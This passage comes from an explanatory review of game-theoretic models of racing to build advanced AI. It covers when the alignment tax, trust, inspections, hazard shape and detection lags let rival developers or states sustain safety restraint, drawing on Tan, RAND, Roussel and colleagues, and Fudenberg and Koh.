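Monitoring follows a similar pattern. Suppose regulators expose unsafe work in half of all rounds, and the developer earns nothing in those rounds. In the same example, unconditional safety becomes risk-dominant at every level of danger if the prize is distant. If the prize is near, monitoring has no effect, because the developer loses some income but keeps its place in the race. A penalty that delayed or disqualified the developer would be more useful.

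Domingos and Han have since run a version of this race with human players, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports a similar test of language models.

### Why fear of ruin may not restrain anyone

In Han and colleagues' model, enough danger makes developers careful, because a winner hit by disaster loses its prize. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a disaster does not restrain either developer when it would hit both the winner and the loser.

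In Tan's model, two states can each deploy an AI system worth V. The probability that the system is safe, q, rises with the time spent on safety research, so the tax takes the form of delay. The first state to deploy, the leader, pays an investment cost I and gets the whole value of a safe system. An unsafe system costs each state D. The expected payoffs are

leader: qV − (1 − q)D − I

follower: −(1 − q)D.

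Leading is better than following if qV is greater than I. The cost of disaster, D, appears in both payoffs and cancels out.

For example, let q be 1/2, I be 1, D be 10 and V be 5. The leader expects −3.5 and the follower expects −5, so each state would rather lead, even though both would get 0 if neither deployed. A state with no rival would deploy only if V were at least 12, but in a race each prefers leading to following once V exceeds 2. Tan calls the range from 2 to 12 the "suicide region", because states in it deploy systems they expect to harm them. A worse disaster widens this region. If D doubles to 20, the upper limit rises to 22 and the lower limit stays at 2.

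Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait. In the AI race, waiting does not protect a state from a disaster that its rival causes. According to the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, Washington and Beijing are already in this position, because both understand that the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid that the other will get it first.

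Fear of disaster can speed up the race if each side considers itself the more careful one. Suppose a state thinks its own system has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50 percent chance. With D at 10 and I at 1, deploying first reduces the expected loss from disaster by 1, which offsets the whole investment. The state would then rather lead than follow, however little the system was worth. For a state that trusts its rival's precautions more than its own, a larger D is instead a reason to hold back.

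Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race much, since it would only raise the estimate of D. This overlooks that a disaster could convince both states that unsafe systems are more common than they had thought. That would lower q, which does not cancel out. In the example, if q fell from 1/2 to 1/4, the value at which leading becomes better than following would rise from 2 to 4. This increase would restrain states only if the expected prize were modest compared with the investment.

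The argument's weak point is its assumption that if one state waits, the other will deploy immediately. If the rival also waited, a state in the example would get 0 by waiting and −3.5 by deploying. Tan acknowledges that a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reaches a different conclusion by treating the rival's behaviour as a choice. In that study, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the study describes the period before a race begins, whereas the suicide region describes a race already under way.

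Adding a larger shared loss to the payoffs in Han and colleagues' table produces both results. Suppose that a disaster also costs every developer L times the value of the prize, whoever caused it, and is equally likely whether one developer cuts corners or both do. At a near-zero tax, mutual safety is an equilibrium if p exceeds 1/(2 + 2L), and it is risk-dominant if p exceeds 1/(1.5 + L). If L is 10, these thresholds are about 5 and 9 percent, compared with 50 and 67 percent if L is zero. But mutual recklessness remains an equilibrium however large L is, for the reason Tan gives. A large shared loss therefore deters a developer from starting a race but does not give one a reason to stop while its rival continues.

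Gan gives another reason the disaster term may not cancel completely. In Gan's model, each laboratory's speed adds to the danger they all face. With three similar laboratories, each contributes a third of the hazard, so one that slows down makes its own survival somewhat more likely even if the others do not slow down. In Tan's model, by contrast, a state that waits gains no safety.

### If a tiny lead does not win everything

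The main reply to this view is that it depends on even the tiniest lead winning the whole prize. In Han and colleagues' model, developers do not differ in capability, and luck plays no part in who wins. The relative tax is the tax divided by the size of those differences or of that luck, so it is infinite for any tax above zero. Even with a tax of 1 percent, the model shows what happens when the relative tax is enormous, because it includes nothing that could make 1 percent small by comparison. Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves similarly when capabilities are public and two teams are almost equally capable.

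By contrast, at Gan's contest sensitivity of 0.075 per month, a laboratory one month ahead of a single rival wins only about 52 percent of the time. The sensitivity would have to be about 29 times as high for the same lead to win 90 percent of the time.

In the table below, a probability replaces the certain win in Han and colleagues' payoffs, which shows how much the results depend on that certainty. The table assumes a near-zero tax, private losses and no interim income, and gives the level of danger above which safety passes each test.

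| Chance that an unsafe developer beats a safe one | Mutual safety is an equilibrium | Safety is risk-dominant | Mutual recklessness is no longer an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 67% | Never |
| 90% | 44% | 57% | 80% |
| 75% | 33% | 40% | 50% |
| 60% | 17% | 18% | 20% |
| 52% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

A danger of 15 percent is far too low to make developers choose safety if the faster one always wins, but more than enough if the faster one wins 52 percent of the time. In the second case, developers do not even need to trust each other. The jump at zero tax also disappears when a smaller tax means a smaller disadvantage. Each reduction then brings the faster developer's chance of winning closer to 50 percent and lowers the danger needed to make developers choose safety, so research that reduces the tax is worthwhile at every step.

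How much a small lead would matter is an empirical question, and there are reasons to doubt that the leader would take everything. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that the prize may not go to a single winner if several developers reach advanced AI at about the same time, or if espionage and independent discovery prevent anyone from monopolising it. Leonard Dung and a co-author argue in *Against racing to AGI* that people who favour racing overestimate how much the winner would gain. Even in Tan's model, giving the loser a share of the prize can offset the effect of a decisive lead. With the numbers used above, the suicide region disappears if the follower receives 45 percent of the system's value.

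Developers act on what they believe about the prize, and they may wrongly believe that the winner takes everything. In the published version of their paper, Han and colleagues note that belief in a race can have consequences that make the race real. A laboratory that expects even the smallest lead to be decisive has a reason to cut corners at any tax above zero. Safety methods with a smaller tax would not change its decision on their own, but evidence that second place is still worth having might.

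## The view that trust decides between two stable outcomes

In some races, including one version of the race between the two laboratories, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. Several writers on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every cognitive task) think the competition between the United States and China is such a race. If they are right, each government would accept the alignment tax without an outside power forcing it to, as long as it was confident enough that the other would accept it too.

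### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, and trust doesn't help, because a side that trusts its rival to hold back still gains by racing. In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each side wants to do whatever the other does, and both prefer mutual restraint.

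The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, argues that no treaty on AI would be stable, because a country that secretly started a crash programme could gain a huge edge. Aschenbrenner would rather have an American-led alliance build a lead of about two years and spend part of it on safety. With a lead of only two months, the alliance would have no margin for safety and would almost certainly race. *Against racing to AGI* sets out this kind of reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma before rejecting it. The payoffs are 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone.

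Like advocates of racing, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. They argue that racing would therefore be extremely dangerous, even for the likely winner. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the leading country's data centres before the system was finished. If the system could overpower another superpower's army, it could also overpower the country that built it. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could use it to overthrow their own democracy.

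Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. Both sets of payoffs make racing the best reply to a rival that races. They differ on whether racing is also better than holding back when the rival holds back.

The answer depends on whether the payoffs include a disaster. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The paper leaves disaster out of this formula because it treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and misalignment as a later one. Any precaution that slows a country down therefore makes it less secure, and both countries cut safety to the minimum. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) also begins with a prisoner's dilemma,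 in which the United States and China sabotage each other, but conditions for cooperation can appear once Root adds the risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

### The RAND model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a model that can produce either game. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk, and exactly one of them develops artificial general intelligence first. That country gains G more than the other. If only one country accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, each loses c because of the added danger.

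Accelerating against a careful rival therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)G and lowers it by c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, but if c is larger, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. Suppose G is 10 and the careful country comes first 30 percent of the time, so x is 0.3. The gain is then 2, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma if c is 1 and gives it both equilibria if c is 3.

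A smaller tax brings x closer to a half, which reduces the gain from accelerating and makes mutual restraint easier to sustain. If c is more than half of G, mutual restraint is stable however large the tax. Mutual acceleration is also stable, though, as long as there is any tax at all. Once one country accelerates, both bear the whole of c whatever the other does, so c cancels out, as it does in Tan's model, and the other country would only reduce its own chance of winning by slowing down. Reducing the tax therefore can't make trust unnecessary unless it removes the tax completely.

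Abraham and colleagues expect the two countries to keep accelerating until both recognise the shared risks and have a way to coordinate. Despite their report's title, they do not conclude that the real race must be a prisoner's dilemma. They also extend the model to a race with many rounds, where restraint is easier if careful development earns more from AI products along the way.

### A race in which pausing reduces the danger

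Roussel and colleagues assume that only the winner's choice affects safety. A country that pauses and still wins causes no disaster, so pausing reduces the danger even if the rival races. As a result, a small enough tax makes both countries careful without any trust in their model, but not in the RAND model.

Each of two countries either races or pauses. If both make the same choice, the leader's odds of winning are e^(Δ/σ), where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty about who will win. Economists call this a logistic contest. A country that races alone multiplies its odds by e^B, where B is the relative tax. A relative tax of 1.1 triples the odds, which raises that country's chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent if the two are equal, or from 25 to 50 percent if it is the weaker one.

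A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The loser gets nothing if W is 1 and as much as the winner if W is 0. Both countries lose C in a disaster, which happens with probability δ if the winner raced. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent figure for δ on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers gave a catastrophe at least a 10 percent chance. Those surveys did not measure how much danger racing adds compared with pausing, so the figure is a rough assumption.

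The model has four possible "worlds", depending on which outcomes are stable.

| World | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| Preemption | Both race |

In Safe Harmony, each country pauses whether or not it trusts the other, whereas in Trust it pauses only if it is confident enough that the other will. Subversion arises only when one country is more capable than the other. The leader can pause because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard sees racing as its best chance of catching up. Preemption is a prisoner's dilemma when the two countries are equally capable.

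Roussel and colleagues express the boundaries between these worlds as values of C. The next table applies their formulas to equal rivals.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |

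If the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low, mutual restraint is stable only if a disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Doubling the uncertainty halves that ratio, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the race.

### The tax thresholds for equal rivals

In Roussel and colleagues' model, δ is both the tax and the risk from racing, so a precaution with a smaller tax also prevents less danger. Letting B and δ vary separately makes it easier to find how large a tax rivals will accept, since a better testing method might halve the delay without changing how dangerous an untested system is. The thresholds below therefore come from an adapted version of their model.

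If two equal rivals both pause, each expects 1 − W/2. Racing could raise a country's chance of winning from a half to at most 1, which would be worth W/2. But a win by racing is worth δ(1 + C) less than a safe win because of the risk of disaster. Let k be the ratio of this loss to the largest possible gain:

k = 2δ(1 + C)/W.

If k is 1 or more, even certain victory is not worth the danger, so mutual restraint is stable at any tax. If k is less than 1, mutual restraint is stable only if

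B ≤ −ln(1 − k).

When both race, a country that switches to pausing wins less often, but its wins become safe. It keeps racing only if the lost wins matter more, so mutual racing is stable only if

B ≥ ln(1 + k/(1 − δ)).

Between equal rivals, the limit for racing is always below the limit for restraint, so there is a band where both outcomes are stable. The next table gives the band for a 15 percent risk and C = 1, with the chance that a country racing alone would win.

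| | W = 1 | W = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| k | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Mutual racing is stable from | B = 0.53 (odds × 1.7, wins 63%) | B = 0.70 (odds × 2.0, wins 67%) |
| Mutual restraint is stable up to | B = 0.92 (odds × 2.5, wins 71%) | B = 1.95 (odds × 7.0, wins 88%) |

The column for W = 1 uses the same payoffs as the two laboratories with the three-month testing programme. Even though the loser gets nothing, both choose safety without any trust as long as B is below 0.53. Letting the loser keep 30 percent of the prize raises both limits, but the limit for restraint rises much more. At Gan's contest sensitivity of 0.075 per month, the band would run from about 7 to 12 months of delay if W is 1, and from about 9 to 26 months if W is 0.7. If a small lead mattered ten times as much, all these delays would be a tenth as long.

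A small tax has this effect only if it removes a substantial danger, because a country has little reason to adopt a precaution, even a very small one, that prevents almost nothing. In the original version of the model, where the danger shrinks with the tax, the band closes as both approach zero. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, equal rivals then pause if C is above about 4 and race if it is below, however small the tax is.

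### When one side leads

When one country leads, the two respond differently to the same tax, much as strong and weak teams do in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The next table again uses a 15 percent risk, with C and W both set to 1.

| Leader's chance if both make the same choice | Mutual restraint is stable up to | Mutual racing is stable from |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | B = 0.92 | B = 0.53 |
| 60% | B = 0.69 | B = 0.63 |
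| 75% | B = 0.51 | B = 0.88 |
| 90% | B = 0.41 | B = 1.51 |

The band where both outcomes are stable disappears once the leader's chance reaches about 62 percent. Above that, the limit for restraint is lower than the limit for racing, and the outcome between the two limits is Subversion. For example, if the leader's chance is 75 percent and B is 0.7, the laggard races and raises its own chance from 25 to 40 percent, but the leader still does better by pausing. The probability of disaster is 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both raced. Building trust would not help here, because the laggard would race even if it were certain the leader would pause.

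These results partly support Aschenbrenner, since a country with a large lead can put more effort into safety. But its lead also makes its rival less willing to hold back. Aschenbrenner's answer is that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer its rival a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. In the model, such a deal would reduce the winner's advantage. If the leader's chance is 75 percent and the loser keeps 30 percent of the prize, the laggard holds back up to a B of 0.85 instead of 0.51. But the laggard would have to trust the winner to keep its promise.

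### How much trust restraint requires

Inside the band, a country's better choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause. Suppose again that a disaster is 15 percent likely, C and W are 1, and a country racing alone would win 68 percent of the time. Pausing is then the better choice only if the country thinks its rival is at least 70 percent likely to pause. That threshold falls to 33 percent if racing alone would win 65 percent of the time, and rises to 89 percent if it would win 70 percent of the time. So even where both outcomes are stable, research that lowers the tax also lowers the amount of trust a country needs to pause.

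Katzke and Futerman argue that a state needs little trust in its rival to hold back, because mutual restraint is so much better than mutual racing. With their illustrative payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do the same. But they also describe a case that requires much more trust. The United States believes that it has a 90 percent chance of controlling the superintelligence it could build, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build one if the United States does not. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build it. To hold back, they would have to be more than 90 percent sure that China would too. This is because racing alone is almost as good as mutual restraint in this case, whereas in the illustrative payoffs it is only a fifth as good.

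Inspections can provide some of this confidence. Katzke and Futerman doubt that promises could bind states when their survival is at stake, but think that states could check on each other. They cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that they endanger the inspected country. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be a smaller problem for superintelligence than for AI in general, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that rivals could see from outside, and would be easy to tell apart from most civilian AI work.

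That second expectation is doubtful if superintelligence emerges from commercial models, since companies could then develop it in the same data centres as their ordinary products. Katzke and Futerman themselves warn that control would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

However, inspections do not have to be very reliable to change the outcome. If racing alone would win 95 percent of the time, the two-by-two race is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing against a careful rival is worth 0.67 and mutual restraint is worth 0.50. Suppose inspectors might catch a cheater before it gained any lead, and its rival would then race too. The cheater would get only 0.28 if caught. Once the chance of being caught exceeds about 42 percent, mutual restraint becomes stable, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma without any change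 in the tax or the prize.

### How much worse a disaster must be than losing

The case for restraint depends heavily on how bad countries think a disaster would be compared with losing. The next table shows this for equal rivals with a 15 percent risk and W set to 1. Losing is worth 0, so if C is 0, a disaster is no worse than losing.

| Cost of disaster (C) | Mutual racing is stable if a lone racer wins at least | Mutual restraint is stable if a lone racer wins at most | Trust needed if a lone racer wins 90% |
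|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 59% | Restraint is not stable |
| 1 | 63% | 71% | Restraint is not stable |
| 2 | 67% | 91% | 98% |
| 4 | 73% | Any chance | 49% |
| 10 | 83% | Any chance | 14% |

If a disaster is no worse than losing, the band almost disappears, and racing becomes a prisoner's dilemma once a lone racer wins more than 59 percent of the time. When C is 10, a country needs only slightly more trust than in Katzke and Futerman's illustration, even if a lone racer would win 90 percent of the time. Mutual racing is still stable in that case, though, so even countries that dread a disaster could end up racing because they mistrust each other.

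Katzke and Futerman assume that states rank complete subjugation and human extinction as equally bad, which corresponds to a C of 0. Their argument can still work if racing is dangerous enough. Besides loss of control, they count war and the collapse of democracy among its dangers. If C is 0 and the total risk is 30 percent instead of 15, the limit for restraint is a B of 0.92, the same as with a C of 1 and a 15 percent risk.

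The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar result in a simpler model, where a country that builds superintelligence alone always wins. Mutual restraint is stable if the probability of doom is greater than V/(V + D), where V is how much better winning is than a world where nobody builds superintelligence, and D is how much worse doom is than that world. If D is nine times V, the threshold is 10 percent. If D equals V, it is 50 percent. Hunter Ash, an opponent of AI treaties whom the post quotes, thinks the probability must be close to 50 percent for deterrence to work. Much of the disagreement between Ash and the post is therefore about how bad doom is compared with how good winning is.

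Ash's main worry is how bad it would be to lose. In the forum post's model, the severity of losing does not affect the threshold, because neither side loses if both hold back, but it does affect how much trust each side needs, because a country that holds back alone risks losing. One commenter adds that winning might be worth more to an individual leader than it is in the model, because a leader who expects superintelligence to defeat ageing might see winning as the difference between dying and living almost forever.

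Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public increasingly believe that uncontrolled AI would do great harm. Their evidence includes a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatens humanity, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the founding of AI safety institutes. This shows that concern has spread, but not that governments fear a disaster more than losing the race. The American government's AI plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

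*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a more basic objection from Aschenbrenner, that governments that take superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also realise that economic and military dominance is at stake. Roussel and colleagues measure C relative to the value of a safe win, so if both grow in proportion, C stays the same. If governments also come to believe that the loser will get less, W rises, and rivals will accept only a smaller tax.

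## When restraint can last in a race played over time

In nearly all the models so far, each racer chooses once. A real developer can watch its rivals and hold back only as long as they do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when such restraint can last. Two firms can keep it up if the tax is small compared with the danger. But if the danger builds up gradually, racing can also remain a stable outcome, however small the tax.

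### Two firms and a moving safety line

At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to advance its capability, from 0 (a complete stop) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge also advances, at a fixed speed g less than 1. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities are at or below the level of safety knowledge. Once the leading firm passes that level, both firms face a hazard, the rate per unit of time at which disaster strikes. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard depends only on how far the leader's capability exceeds safety knowledge.

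Fudenberg and Koh say a firm is pacing when it stays exactly level with safety, which advances at speed g. A racing firm moves at full speed, which is 1. The alignment tax is the speed that a pacing firm gives up, 1 − g. If g is 0.8, the tax is 20 percent.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when a firm's capability rises by 0.01, its profit rises by about α percent and its rival's falls by about β percent. They assume α is larger than β, so both firms' profits grow when they advance together. The race has no finish line or single prize, so a firm that is slightly behind earns slightly less, whereas in Han and colleagues' model it can lose everything.

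The next table shows how fast a firm's profit grows before counting the danger. The last column uses α = 2, β = 1 and a tax of 20 percent.

| What the firms do | Growth rate of a firm's profit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | α − β | 1.0 |
| Both pace | g(α − β) | 0.8 |
| The firm paces and its rival races | gα − β | 0.6 |

A firm that holds back loses 0.2 of growth if its rival also holds back and 0.4 if it does not. A firm should give up growth only to avoid a hazard larger than the growth it loses. With a hazard of 0.3, a firm should therefore hold back only if its rival also does.

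### Where the two cutoffs come from

The same comparison gives Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem. If the hazard changes during the race, they replace it with the effective hazard, the constant rate that would make perpetual racing worth the same to a firm. They look for equilibria where each firm's speed depends only on the current positions of the two firms and of safety. The speed must be the firm's best choice in every position, including those the firms never reach in equilibrium.

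| Effective hazard | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff exists because a firm that starts level with its rival can guarantee itself at least the payoff of a mutual race by racing forever, since the rival can at best keep up. Compared with joint pacing, a mutual race raises profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β) and raises the danger by the effective hazard. If the extra growth exceeds the extra danger, either firm gains by abandoning pacing.

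For the upper cutoff, consider a firm that is level with safety and slightly ahead of a rival that always races. The leader can pace until the rival has nearly caught up, then race again. While it paces, there is no hazard, but its profit grows more slowly by (1 − g)α. The harm from the rival, β, doesn't affect the leader's choice because the rival moves at full speed either way. If the hazard the leader avoids is larger than the growth it gives up, always racing is not its best choice.

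Between the cutoffs, a leader's decision depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the tax is 50 percent, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader is 0.1 ahead. Racing at once is worth 0.345 to the leader, measured against its initial profit. If it slows down and its rival keeps racing after catching up, it gets 0.340. If both firms pace from then on, the paper's formulas give the leader 0.370.

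The upper cutoff is less secure than the lower one because it depends on what a firm would do with a lead. If two firms are exactly level and one is certain to race, the other would fall behind by slowing down without reducing the danger, since its rival's capability would keep the hazard just as high. Tan describes the same problem for two states. Fudenberg and Koh exclude this outcome at high hazards by requiring each firm's plan to make sense in positions where it leads. Under the weaker requirement of a Nash equilibrium, two level firms could race forever, however great the danger.

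### The limits on the tax

Suppose the hazard is the same, λ, however far the leader is beyond safety. Rearranging the cutoffs then gives limits on the tax:

- always racing stops being an equilibrium when the tax is below λ/α;
- pacing stops being an equilibrium when the tax is above λ/(α − β).

With α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.3, these limits are 15 and 30 percent. At a tax of 10 percent, the firms pace without needing to trust each other. At 20 percent, they pace only if each expects the other to, and at 40 percent they race.

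Both limits depend on how much capability matters to profits. If α and β double, so that customers respond twice as strongly to a difference in capability, the limits halve to 0.075 and 0.15. Doubling the hazard instead would double the limits. A firm therefore weighs the tax, multiplied by the commercial value of capability, against the danger that the tax removes.

Threats do not raise the limit for pacing. A firm could threaten to race forever if its rival breaks away, but the rival can still secure the payoff of a mutual race, so the threat works only when that payoff is no better than pacing. When firms are patient enough, Fudenberg and Koh construct a more elaborate cooperative equilibrium in which the firms take turns, one advancing at full speed while the other waits. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they expose themselves to disaster.

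### A tiny tax when danger builds gradually

If the hazard is constant, a system barely beyond what researchers know how to control is as dangerous as one far beyond it. It may be more realistic to assume that the hazard starts at zero at that limit and rises by κ for each unit of distance beyond it. Under this assumption, even a tax near zero may not remove the racing equilibrium.

When two firms start level with safety and race for a time t, they end up (1 − g)t beyond it, so the hazard has reached κ(1 − g)t. Let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits. Profits in a mutual race grow at α − β, so their present value shrinks at the rate r − α + β. Weighted by these values, the average date of a firm's profits is 1/(r − α + β) from now. For small taxes, the effective hazard is approximately the hazard at that date:

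κ(1 − g)/(r − α + β).

Both cutoffs also contain the factor 1 − g, so it cancels. As the tax approaches zero, pacing is an equilibrium only if κ is at least

(r − α + β)(α − β),

and racing remains one as long as κ is no larger than

(r − α + β)α.

With α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3, these limits are 2 and 4. If κ is 3, both outcomes are stable at every tax from just above zero to about 56 percent. If κ is 1, the firms race at any positive tax.

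The next table gives the exact limits at larger taxes, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas. The last two columns show what happens if κ is 3 and the firms race.

| Tax | Pacing is stable if κ is at least | Racing is stable if κ is at most | Chance of disaster within one unit of time | Time by which disaster is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 | 7.5 | 53% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 4.8 | 14% | 2.1 |
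| 1% | 2.0 | 4.1 | 1.5% | 6.8 |

Cutting the tax from 50 to 10 percent removes the racing equilibrium if κ is 5, but no cut removes it if κ is 3. A lower tax still makes racing less dangerous in the near future, because the firms move away from safety more slowly.

Racing persists because a small tax postpones the danger until the firms hardly care about it. At a tax of 1 percent, disaster becomes more likely than not only after 6.8 units of time. Even if no disaster ever happened, profits after that date would make up about a millionth of what the race is worth to a firm today. That later future may still matter a great deal to everyone else. If the firms race forever, disaster is certain eventually at any tax above zero.

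More patient firms, which have a lower r, are easier to restrain. If r is 1.5 instead of 3, the limits for κ near a zero tax fall from 2 and 4 to 0.5 and 1. With κ at 3, firms would pace at the lower r but might not at the higher one.

Whether a small enough tax keeps rivals safe depends more on the form of the hazard than on its size. If the first step beyond safety carries a risk that stays the same however small the step, even a slight one, then some positive tax is low enough to remove the racing equilibrium. With a constant hazard of 0.01, for example, that tax is 0.5 percent. If the risk shrinks in proportion to the step, there may be no such tax. It is uncertain which case describes AI. The risk would shrink with the step if AI's failures worsened gradually, but not if a system could escape control as soon as it passed some level of ability.

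### When capability is already ahead of safety

Pacing starts when capability and safety are level. If the firms' capability is already ahead of safety, they have to stop and wait for safety to catch up. While they wait, their profits do not grow, and they still face the hazard of the systems they have built. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms level with each other will wait only if their capability is not too far ahead of safety. Beyond a certain gap they race forever, even at an alignment tax where they would have paced if capability and safety had started level.

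That distance can be very short. With a constant hazard of 0.3, α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate of r = 3 and time measured in years, level firms facing a 20 percent tax will pause only if safety would catch up within about 15 days. A 10 percent tax extends this limit to a month, and a tax near zero extends it to only about six weeks. At the 20 percent tax, halving the discount rate to 1.5 raises the limit from 15 days to 46.

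A discount rate of 3 per year is extreme, since it makes a dollar of profit a year from now worth 5 cents today. If the unit of time is a decade, the discount rate is 30 percent a year, the hazard is 3 percent a year, and the pauses are ten times as long. With either unit, the limits on the tax are the same, and developers that want to show restraint have a strong reason to start before capability gets far ahead of safety, because reducing the tax later may not restore restraint.

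A firm with a lead can pause at once and let its rival catch up, race for a while and then pause, or never pause. The rival races until it catches up. So even in an equilibrium based on restraint, the firm behind races at full speed, which an observer could easily mistake for a refusal to cooperate.

### Why fiercer rivalry can help

When the hazard is constant, pacing can last under a larger tax if a rival's progress hurts a firm more. In the next table, α stays at 2 and λ at 0.3.

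| Harm from the rival's progress (β) | Racing disappears below a tax of | Pacing can last up to a tax of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 20% |
| 1 | 15% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 15% | 60% |

When both firms race, each one's progress partly cancels the other's gains. A larger β, meaning fiercer rivalry, cancels more of these gains. This makes a mutual race less attractive than advancing together at a safe speed, and a worse punishment for a firm that breaks away. But a larger β does not make a firm hold back while the other races, so the limit below which racing disappears stays the same. The range where both mutual racing and mutual restraint are stable therefore widens, and the outcome depends on trust between the firms in more cases.

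This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that more enmity lowers the threshold for safety. But their teams choose only once, so none can respond when another cuts corners, and more enmity only makes winning more valuable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival can respond by racing, and a larger β makes that response more painful. Disaster is also worse than falling behind, however large β is, because a firm that falls behind still earns something.

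The benefit disappears if competition also raises the reward for a firm's own progress. Suppose customers become quicker to switch to the better product, so that α rises from 2 to 3 and β from 1 to 2. Their difference is still 1, so pacing can still last up to a tax of 30 percent. But the tax below which racing disappears falls from 15 to 10 percent. At a tax of 12 percent, firms that previously needed no trust to avoid racing now need it.

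With a gradual hazard, more rivalry can also make racing harder to remove. Raising β from 1 to 1.5 lowers the limit for pacing near a zero tax from 2 to 1.25, but raises the limit for racing from 4 to 5. A larger β slows profit growth in a mutual race, so the firms put less weight on the distant future, when most of the danger would come.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study a related race where greater sensitivity to a lead is harmful. Safety does not advance in this race, and a firm that stops can never restart. The hazard rises as the technology advances and disappears once both firms have stopped. In one example, the firms split a growing prize, and their shares can depend on their relative technology. If the shares are equal regardless of technology, the firms stop after 1.0 unit of time, with a 22 percent chance that disaster strikes first. At a moderate sensitivity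 to technology, the firms continue for 3.5 units in the equilibrium they calculate, because each step forward wins a firm a larger share of the prize, and the chance of disaster rises to 78 percent.

### Hidden progress and slow detection

The pacing equilibrium assumes that each firm immediately sees what the other is doing. But a laboratory may use a new model internally for months before releasing it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version where each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys its model. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead of (1 − g) times the lag, and keeps it even if its rival then races too.

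The lag matters only for taxes in the middle range. With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and a constant hazard of 0.3, firms can sustain pacing at any lag if the tax is 15 percent or less, and at no lag if it is above 30 percent. The next table shows the longest lag they can tolerate for taxes between these two levels, with time in years.

| Tax | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 16% | 11 months |
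| 20% | 3.7 months |
| 25% | 1.2 months |
| 30% | None |

A few points of tax can thus determine whether checks are needed annually or monthly. Lowering the tax and revealing progress sooner are partial substitutes. Rivalry still helps, since raising β to 1.5 extends the tolerable lag at a 20 percent tax from 3.7 to 4.9 months. However, mutual racing is a Nash equilibrium at every lag and level of danger.

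Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their progress before deployment. One way to do this is to let outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, work inside laboratories and track unreleased AI systems. This version of Fudenberg and Koh's model probably understates the need for such evaluators, because it includes only the danger from deployed systems. A system can also do harm while a laboratory is using it internally.

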